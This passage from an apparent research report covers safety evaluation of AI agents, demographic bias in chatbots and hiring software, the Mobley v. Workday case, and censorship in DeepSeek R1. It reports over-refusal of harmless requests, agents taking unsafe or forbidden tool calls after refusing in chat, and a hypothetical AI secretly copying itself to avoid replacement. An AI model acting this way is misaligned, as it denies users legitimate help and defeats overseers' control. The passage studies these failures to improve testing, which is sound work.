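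The gain for map-reduce in the fourth row also needs careful interpretation, because three-quarters of those requests are harmless and a scaffold that makes a model more likely to answer any request can raise the score. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 57.1 per cent. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous requests with map-reduce, 83.2 per cent instead of 94.4 per cent.

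Averaging across models hides even more. The average sycophancy score barely changed with map-reduce, but on the same questions Opus's score fell 16.8 points, from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, and Llama's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. A firm that chose Opus over Llama because it was less sycophantic would have lost almost all of that advantage by using it in this scaffold.

Gringras found one possible reason after the fact. When Opus split up a task, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinion about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Llama. Both models gave in to the user far more often when their sub-questions included such mentions. But the questions with these mentions also differed in other ways from those without, so the mentions may not have caused the sycophancy.

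### Scores with and without answer options

Losing the answer options matters partly because models score differently without them, even with no scaffold. Gringras put each of 220 questions to five models twice, once with options and once asking for an answer in the model's own words. Without options, the sycophancy score rose from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent, TruthfulQA from 79.3 to 85.0 and BBQ from 94.3 to 99.2. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 85.4 to 76.2. These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points are at least as large as many of the scaffold effects.

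The model weights and the substance of each question were the same in both forms, so the gaps do not mean that the models became safer or more ignorant. The questions were asked and marked differently. A program checked the multiple-choice letters against an answer key, while another language model judged the free answers, so part of each gap may come from a lenient or strict judge. In the sycophancy questions, the multiple-choice form also lists the flattering answer as an option.

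The choice of form can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus when the test included options (57.1 per cent against 42.1), but less often when it did not (60.0 per cent against 75.0). Neither result is a model's true level of sycophancy, and a developer could honestly publish either.

BBQ scores rose when Gringras removed the answer options and fell when map-reduce removed them, but the two experiments differed in other ways. In the format experiment, the model still received the rest of the question. In map-reduce, each worker receives only a fragment, and another call must then turn its answer into a letter. The experiments also used different scoring, so we can't tell from them how much each of these changes contributed.

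### The same fact in a judgement and an action

In all of Gringras's scaffolds, the model ends by answering a question. An agent may instead send a file or grant someone access to a server. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that recognises an action as unsafe also avoids taking it.

One paper introduces 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action, such as sending a dataset to an outside recipient. The two situations in each pair differ in a single fact. In one pair, the safe dataset holds regional totals and the unsafe one holds individual medical fields. Other pairs change whether someone has authorised the action, whether a rule permits it, or whether it stays within an agreed purpose.

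Six models faced each situation in three tests. In the judgement test, the model only said whether to allow or block the action. In the checkpoint test, it played the agent and could take the action or stop. In the open test, it carried on with the task and could take the action, choose another or stop. The table gives the percentage of unsafe cases in which each model allowed or took the action.

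| Model | Judgement | Checkpoint | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8 | 30.6 | 58.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 46.1 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0 | 72.1 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.6 | 56.1 | 98.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 27.5 | 45.9 | 59.6 |

Every model was less careful the closer the test came to ordinary agent work. To allow for general caution, Chen and colleagues also calculated each model's sensitivity to the changed fact:

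sensitivity = P(lets the action through | safe) − P(lets the action through | unsafe)

A model that ignored the fact would have a sensitivity of zero. GLM's sensitivity was 58.8 points in the judgement test and 1.7 in the open test, so the fact often changed its verdict but had almost no effect on what it did. Qwen's sensitivity fell less, from 73.2 to 42.0.

No single correction would convert one score into the other. When the changed fact was an explicit rule against the action, Qwen's sensitivity fell from 94.5 points to 79.6 in the open test, while DeepSeek's fell from 88.3 to 5.8.

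The checkpoint differs from the open test in its wording and in whether the model may take other actions, and a follow-up experiment tested these differences separately. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Allowing other actions had no consistent effect. Without the checkpoint wording, allowing them cut DeepSeek's sensitivity from 42.1 points to 9.7 and raised Mistral's from 19.9 to 38.2, although the models hardly ever chose another action. A builder could probably make many agents more careful by adding a checkpoint before risky steps, but would have to test how well it worked with the chosen model.

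Chen and colleagues recorded only the model's first response and did not carry out any actions. In the follow-up, they told the models that the environment was a mock one, which may have made the models more careless than they would be in a real company. A few of the unsafe cases may also be debatable, since two people checked 120 pairs and both approved every aspect of only 105. But debatable cases cannot explain why the same model treated the same case differently from one test to the next.

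### Questionnaires as evidence about agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that this problem affects most current tests of models' values and behaviour. These tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what is right or what it would do. Anyone who treats the answers as evidence about agents assumes that the answers also hold for the same model inside a scaffold.

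In one example, an AI system works inside a technology company that will replace it with a safer version tomorrow. A questionnaire states this plainly and asks whether the system would secretly copy itself. A real agent would see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email that mentions an update in passing. It would have to infer that the update meant its own replacement.

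The two situations differ in four ways. The agent's input is longer and messier, and nobody has picked out the morally important facts. Its output is a series of commands instead of a choice between two answers, and each command may look harmless. It also responds to the results of earlier steps, so a bad plan can develop gradually. The scaffold gives the model a memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how it processes information.

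Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is weaker than it looks. They mention a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent. This shows that scaffolds can make models more capable, but not that they change models' values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is still open.

Gringras's near-zero averages for ReAct and the critic give questionnaires little support, because the model was still answering a questionnaire inside the scaffold. The only tools in the ReAct version were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used them in about a quarter of runs. Most of the four differences were therefore small or absent. The averages do count against the broader claim that any scaffold makes a model's scores worthless, since ReAct left the BBQ, TruthfulQA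 and sycophancy scores almost unchanged.

Tests in which models can act give the argument more support. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools for tasks such as making wire transfers or changing students' grades. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The second version of each request named the tools, which may have encouraged the models to use them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that six leading models, including GPT-5.2, sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call.

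How a model judges an action tells you something about what it will do, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young go too far when they call questionnaires essentially invalid as tests of broad tendencies such as safety. Chen and colleagues compared sensitivity in judgement with sensitivity in an open test across 24 combinations of model and type of fact, and found a rank correlation of 0.47. Sensitivity was lower in the open test in all 24. This suggests that a bad questionnaire result is a reason to worry about the agent too, but a good one is not enough to show that the agent is safe.

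Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept questionnaires as tests for narrow risks that arise only in chat. For agents, they want proof that a test detects what it claims to. Psychologists check an extraversion questionnaire by comparing its results with how outgoing people actually are. Researchers could similarly train some models to misbehave in a known way and see whether the test catches them across various scaffolds.

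### Certifying a bare model

If a developer tests its model through the API and certifies that it is safe, the evidence supports a claim about only one version of the model, asked one kind of question and marked in one way. The developer also needs to check which version it tested. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

A single overall score is especially hard to defend. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would separate the models if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 0.88.

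The developer could test more than the bare model. Gringras recommends testing with both question formats and at least one scaffold that splits up tasks, and checking whether safety instructions reach the workers. Leading developers already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for tests with tools and scaffolds. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that other firms build most scaffolds, and the developer cannot test products that do not exist yet.

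The firm that combines a model with a scaffold is often the first that can test the two together. It can do this without the weights, since all of these experiments on closed models ran through ordinary APIs. It can also fix some of the problems it finds. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen.

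If unsafe actions remain after such repairs, the builder can choose another model or withhold the tool, but only someone able to retrain the model can try to remove the tendency. If the model is closed, the builder usually has to report the problem to the developer. These reports are more useful if the developer publishes the exact conditions of its own tests, because the builder can then repeat the tests inside its scaffold and show where the results differ.

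## Demographic bias in chatbots, agents and hiring software

Demographic bias is unequal treatment because of race, sex, age or a similar trait, and it usually becomes visible only when someone compares how a system treats many people. Bias in a chatbot usually affects the user, who may get a stereotyped reply, while bias in hiring software affects an applicant, who may never learn that a model read her CV. A developer can test for bias in a chatbot with its own chat records, but bias in hiring software also depends on job advertisements, settings and applicants that the developer may never see.

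### User names in ChatGPT

In 2024, OpenAI published a large test of bias towards chatbot users, on models it has since replaced. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) sent the opening messages of real conversations to the model again under different stored names and compared the answers. They replayed only the opening messages because a different first answer would have changed what the user wrote next.

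The test covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, with names that suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Such a difference can arise by chance, so they subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fit it.

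For gender, the rate was below 0.1 per cent for every model on a random sample of English prompts. Rates were highest in open-ended tasks. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2 per cent when users asked for a story, while the others stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The accuracy and clarity of the answers did not differ significantly between groups. The figures for race are less certain because human raters, who agreed closely with the judging model on gender, agreed with it less on race.

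Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. Since this training changes the weights, firms that use the same model through an API should get some of the benefit, though the study did not measure how much. But the stored name reaches the model through a feature of ChatGPT. A builder that puts customers' names into its own prompts creates a similar situation with wording that OpenAI has not tested.

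A small change in a prompt's wording can affect whether a chatbot's answers vary with the user's name. The researchers took the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Here "ece" could mean either early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT's mix of teaching and engineering projects differed depending on whether the stored name was Ashley or Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

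### Agents with an assigned identity

Researchers studying agents have instead mostly tested whether giving the agent itself an identity changes what it does. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, told agents at the start of a session that they were, for example, Black, Muslim, female or a farmer. They tried 23 such personas on three models and five kinds of task: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping, a card game, computer commands and database queries.

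The largest loss was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell 26.2 points, from 71.2 to 45.0, with the persona of someone from Africa. Qwen3's largest loss among the racial and geographic personas came when it played as a White person and its score fell from 61.7 to 37.9, which makes it less clear that DeepSeek's drop reflects a stereotype about ability. Across the three models, 17 of the 18 card-game scores with these personas were below the model's normal score. In household chores, five of the six personas raised DeepSeek's score and the other left it unchanged. Scores for computer commands and database queries typically moved by only 2 to 5 per cent.

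Some of the card-game losses may therefore come from playing any role. The sessions without a persona also lacked the opening exchange that assigned one, so a neutral role would have made a better comparison. Cao and colleagues gave the personas only to agents, not to the models in chat. They also did not test how an agent treats the people it serves. A customer from Africa would not trigger this effect unless the builder's program turned her details into the agent's own role.

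Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, applied role-play to everyday choices. For each scenario, GPT-5.4 played 20 invented people from each group and chose between two reasonable actions. The researchers then calculated

gap = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate

for one of the actions. In a scenario about the census, only 25 per cent of the very conservative characters filled it in online, while everyone in the other political groups did. The resulting atlas contains 506 scenarios with a statistically significant gap by race, gender identity or political ideology.

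That number does not measure how common bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. When a scenario produced no significant gap, they could replace it up to three times. With four attempts and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, luck alone could have produced about 150 cases from the 804 combinations of activity and trait they set out to test, but hardly 506. Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, also put the groups in the same order in more than 90 per cent of the 306 scenarios that the researchers repeated.

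Small assumptions like these could add up if a personal assistant made them about its user. In 20 scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for White, Black and Asian characters. An assistant that applied the same pattern to a Native American user might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving her with less evidence for a later complaint. But Alexander and colleagues did not test a deployed assistant, and they measured only choices, without running a matching test in chat. They built on a 2025 study by Li, Shirado and Das, which found bias in agents' actions even though the model showed little explicit bias.

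### Bias in an agent's memory

An agent that remembers earlier conversations can also pick up prejudice from its user. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected six models to three memory programs and ran each combination through 100 exchanges. Another model rewrote up to 30 per cent of the user's questions to place an ordinary problem inside a prejudiced story, such as a complaint that blamed a colleague's mistake on her age.

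Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the model to score people who differed only in a demographic trait, for example by predicting their salaries. They measured unfairness as the spread of the groups' average scores:

spread = √[(1/K) Σ(sₖ − s̄)²]

where K is the number of groups, sₖ is the average score for group k, and s̄ is the average across groups. If every group gets the same average, the spread is zero.

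With 30 per cent of the questions rewritten, DeepSeek-V3.1's spread grew by 5.65 points across 80 exchanges when it used the memory program Mem0, but by 1.72 points when it used another, Letta. The closed models changed less overall. Stories about one trait also increased bias on another in about 70 per cent of the combinations tested.

This experiment compares the same model before and after its memory fills, rather than comparing its behaviour in chat with its actions. It shows that bias can grow while the weights stay fixed, in stored text that the system builder controls. A standing instruction to stay neutral cut the growth by only 4 per cent for DeepSeek and 15 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku with the memory program LangMem. Having DeepSeek check remembered passages and label the biased ones cut it by 43 to 55 per cent. A builder could add such a check without access to the weights of the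 model that makes the decisions.

### Chatbot scores and recruitment scores

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing chat with decisions because they tested the same eight models in nine uses, including chatbots and recruitment. They conclude that bias in one use does not predict bias in another. Their scores only partly support this. Llama 8B got the best fairness score on BOLD, a test of the tone of open-ended text, but came sixth in recruitment. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between BOLD and recruitment works out at only about 0.1.

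Scores on BBQ, the stereotype test used in the scaffold experiments, have a correlation of about 0.8 with the recruitment results. Much of that correlation comes from the three small Llama models, which did badly on both, and eight models are too few for a firm estimate. Still, a chat-style test can provide some information about bias in hiring, depending on the test.

A model's measured bias also depends on the format of the test. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on the same BBQ questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how they listed the options and whether the answer came before its explanation. In the median case, the format accounted for more than half of the variation in the bias score. Some scores changed sign, so that a model appeared biased against a group in one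 format and in its favour in another. A published score therefore partly reflects the test's format, which an employer's own software may not use.

### Anti-bias instructions and company details

Hiring software gives a model far more text than a benchmark question does. A typical prompt might describe the employer and how selective it wants to be. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether instructions that prevent bias in a simple prompt still work when these details are added.

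The researchers used real CVs from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In some versions, the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, taken from the public careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors. In others, they told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

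The instructions worked with the simple prompt, and the four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. With Meta's details added, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study's main results was 12 points. All the significant gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

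The effect was hard to predict. The gap with Meta's details disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the researchers asked for only the top 10 per cent. In one set of tests, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter checking the explanations for signs of bias would have found none.

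Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. As a model reads text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for two groups of names, which gave them a direction u associated with race or gender. They then adjusted each activation v:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the adjustment, every candidate has the value b along u, so the model can no longer use that difference. The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points in the open-weight models, and scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

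Only someone who runs the model can make this change, because an ordinary API customer can edit the prompt but not the activations. But the bias appeared only when the prompt included the employer's own details, so a developer that tested just the simple prompt would have missed it. The experiment simplified real hiring by leaving out detailed job descriptions. It also covered only two racial groups and did not test age or disability, which are both central to the best-known lawsuit over hiring software.

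### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and got none of them, often being rejected within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

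Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. His main claims are for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

She started from an older principle that someone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf can be liable as its agent. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she applied this to software based on Mobley's allegation that employers had handed over part of the job of choosing and rejecting applicants. He also alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote, which would mean that Workday was taking part in the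 decision.

The judge saw no meaningful difference between human and software decision-makers for this purpose, according to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2024). Otherwise, an employer could hand a discriminatory process to software whose maker would escape liability. But she added that many software vendors are not agents, because employers have not delegated any traditional function to them. On this reasoning, a firm that only stores applications would be treated differently from one that ranks them.

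Three of Mobley's other theories failed, according to the legal research service Midpage: that Workday was an employment agency, that it discriminated intentionally, and that it aided and abetted discrimination under California law. The judge let Mobley amend only the aiding and abetting claim. On intent, the summary published with Judge Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* notes that Mobley had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. At this stage, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

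In May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily approved a collective action in the case over age discrimination, which other applicants could choose to join. She wrote that the applicants "are alike in the central way that matters", as quoted by People of Color in Tech (2026), because Workday's recommendations had allegedly made them all compete on unequal terms. In March 2026, she rejected the argument that the federal age discrimination law does not cover job applicants, HR Dive reported. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal before the end of the case.

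A June 2026 ruling in the case against Workday may matter most to other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law, a vendor acting for an employer is liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. Applicants in other states can also use that law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. The judge also allowed a claim that the software screens people out through signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

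On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. The court will hear the motion to break up the collective on March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

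Workday's point about configuration is factually plausible. Karvonen and Marks found that details about an employer can change the size of a bias, although they did not test Workday's tools. But the same point makes it harder for any vendor to use one central test to assure all its customers that a product is fair.

Holding the vendor liable would not release the employer. Sellers reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, expects employers to check outside tools for bias. According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5 has also barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026.

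### What each firm could have measured

Suppose a vendor builds a screening tool on another company's language model, and an employer uses it. Each of the three firms could run a different test.

| Firm | What it could measure | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether changing a name or age changes the decision, across many invented employers; whether retraining or an internal adjustment removes the effect | The vendor's prompts, the employers' settings and the real applicants |
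| Vendor | The same effect in the finished product, under each customer's settings; which features each customer switched on | The inside of a closed model; customers' applicant records, if its contracts restrict their use |
| Employer | The share of its real applicants from each group who pass each stage; the effect of test applications that differ in one trait | The vendor's prompts, the model's weights and results at other employers |

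In *Mobley*, the first two roles seem to overlap. Workday offers its own matching feature, and in 2024 it bought HiredScore, which developed the other two features. It could therefore test the tools and change them.

In a paired test where two CVs differ only in the name, a different decision shows that the software responded to the name. A difference in pass rates among real applicants could instead reflect their qualifications, but it can also reveal effects that a test with invented CVs may miss, such as a penalty for career gaps that falls mainly on people who have been ill.

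New York City's Local Law 144 relies on pass rates. It requires an audit of certain hiring tools and a report of their impact ratios, which for each group is

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Under a rule of thumb in federal guidance, a ratio below four-fifths between two groups' selection rates is a warning sign. A gap of 12 percentage points can fall on either side of that threshold. If 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another get interviews, the ratio is 0.76, but if the rates are 90 and 78 per cent, it is 0.87.

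Combining results from several employers can hide racial disparities at each one. Suppose a tool passes 60 per cent of White applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants at a warehouse, and the reverse at an office. If each group has as many applicants at the office as at the warehouse, the combined pass rates are equal. The vendor's audit then shows a ratio of 1, although the ratio at each employer is 0.67. Sellers mentions Stanford University research that found a tool can pass an audit of its overall results and still systematically screen out Black applicants. Employers therefore need figures for their own applicants, though a small firm may have too few applicants for a reliable estimate. New York's law carries penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but Mills notes that the state comptroller criticised its enforcement in December 2025.

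Applicants who go to court may not get to see any of these measurements. Mobley and the other plaintiffs asked Workday for its bias-testing data. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 that Workday could keep the data confidential because its lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company had a legal right to obtain them on demand. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

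The judge did order Workday to produce documents about the demographics of its workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the documents could show what it knew about possible disparities. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep the results privileged. A vendor that follows this advice may know more about its product's bias than the employers who use it or the applicants it screens.

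## Political censorship in DeepSeek's app, API and downloadable weights

Outsiders can run an open-weight model by itself and compare it with the developer's product, which helps them tell whether a bias comes from the weights or from a filter. The applicants suing Workday cannot inspect and test its software themselves.

The best-studied example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which normally writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and users can read both. People can use it through DeepSeek's app, through an API or by downloading the weights. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. The government can also hold a company liable for content that the company did not know was illegal, according to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*.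 DeepSeek therefore has a reason to control both what its model learns and what its products display.

### Filters in the app and the API

Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked the app about the suppression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, it displayed paragraphs about human rights violations and then replaced them with a stock message. Evidently, the model wrote an answer and a separate program removed it. Lin describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor both questions and answers.

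Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that China had censored. For 12 topics (1.9 per cent), the API returned either a blank response or the error "Content Exists Risk". The error shows that the server was blocking some requests.

For another 72 topics (11 per cent), R1's reasoning discussed the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of the 20 uncensored comparison topics produced either result. The keyword test is crude, since an answer could name the topic and still repeat the government's position. It also cannot show whether the weights or a filter caused the change.

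### How *R1dacted* tested the weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the censorship that remains in the released model. They defined 96 sensitive categories using 1,965 deleted articles archived by China Digital Times, a news organisation that tracks Chinese censorship. They then collected questions in these categories from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more.

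Other companies' models also refuse some questions about China, because the questions are dangerous for reasons unrelated to politics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of the prompts in an existing collection of 1,156 on sensitive Chinese subjects. Naseh and colleagues therefore discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept only the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030 in English.

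R1 skipped its reasoning in all the censored responses. In 97.3 per cent of them, it gave a formulaic answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that it looked forward to reunification. In the other 2.7 per cent, it refused to answer. A refusal at least alerts the user that something is missing, but a company that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

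R1's censorship rate on the original questions is 100 per cent by definition because of how the researchers chose them. To measure how strongly R1 censors each subject, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 per cent of the questions in 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign, it censored two-thirds of the questions.

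These rates are far higher than the 13 per cent that Qiu and colleagues found through the API, although the API also has a filter. The two studies measured censorship differently. A formulaic answer about Taiwan counts as censored in *R1dacted* but would pass the keyword test because it mentions Taiwan. The questions also differed in language and wording.

Censorship also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues found none when they asked R1 to summarise or translate the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A firm could therefore test a translation tool built on R1 and find nothing wrong, even though the same weights would cause a serious problem for a firm using them to answer customers' questions.

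### Distilled and retrained versions of R1

Naseh and colleagues also put the 10,030 questions to several related models.

| Model | How the researchers reached it | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Released model | 100%, because of how they chose the questions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure service | 12.92% formulaic answers and 0.48% refusals |
| Six distilled versions of R1 | Their own computers | 0.15% to 0.30%, depending on the version |
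| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Local copy | 0.13% (13 clear refusals) |
| Perplexity's R1-1776 | Perplexity's API | None |

V3 is DeepSeek's general-purpose model, and it contributed to R1's training. V3 censored much less than R1, which suggests that the later training of R1 added much of the censorship. But the comparison favours V3, because the researchers chose questions that R1 censored and did not look for questions that only V3 censors. They also used V3 through another company's service, which may have its own filters.

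The distilled versions are smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. They contain none of R1's weights, so they could learn its censorship only from those answers. Their low censorship rates would make sense if few of the answers concerned politics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites *R1dacted* as evidence that the censorship transfers to distilled models, but the measurements in *R1dacted* show that very little did.

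The full R1 is too large for an ordinary laptop, and many people who say they run R1 at home are using a distilled version. Fortune found censorship far less consistent in these versions than in the app. The full R1 weights also censor heavily, so someone who compared only the app and a distilled version might wrongly conclude that the app's filter does all the censoring.

For QwQ, a filter seems to account for most of the censorship. The local copy refused almost nothing, while Alibaba's web chat was much stricter with the same model. Naseh and colleagues give no rate for the web chat. Unlike with R1, moving QwQ to another server would therefore remove most of the censorship they observed.

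Outsiders can also change the weights. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored subjects to make R1-1776, which gave none of the formulaic answers or refusals that the researchers counted. Others have edited or compressed the weights to remove the parts most associated with censorship. According to Lin, they report that the resulting models answer political questions and keep most of their other abilities.

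A model that answers every question may still slant its answers. In early 2025, the China Media Project, a research group, asked R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. R1's reasoning mentioned an official estimate of about 5,000 and noted that others disputed it, but its answer left out the number and praised the government's relief work. A smaller version that volunteers had modified to be "uncensored" followed the same pattern.

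The group also asked the modified version, in English, how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese. It answered 50 to 60 per cent and then cast doubt on that figure, but it gave a plain percentage when asked how many people in Britain identify as Scottish. These are only a few hand-picked questions, and nobody put them to R1-1776. Still, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that, in its own tests, developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove this kind of slant. Retraining can clearly stop a model from refusing, but there is much weaker evidence that it also removes the slant.

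### Newer Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In late 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a share of about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

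In February 2026, Ko found the opposite pattern in a smaller test. He asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, in both Chinese and English, and passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. The newer Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language.

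The results can't support the suggestion by Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, that the Chinese developers deliberately aimed their models' propaganda at English speakers. With only ten questions, a gap between the two languages as large as DeepSeek's would arise by chance at least one time in eight. Ko also did most of the scoring himself. The low scores in both languages are better evidence that the bias has continued into newer models than the gap is of a deliberate plan.

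The language of a prompt may matter less in the companies' own chatbots. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of more than 100 prompts on DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie, in which the chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Those chatbots may have filters that a downloaded model lacks, so the results do not contradict CAISI's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only that newer model's abilities and cost.

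### Code for Tibetan and Uyghur organisations

Political bias could also affect work unrelated to politics. The American security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code, changing only the description of the customer between requests. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or API, so no DeepSeek filter could have affected the results.

CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", which it put in the system prompt. It ran each combination five times and used another language model to assess the code's security. That model identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

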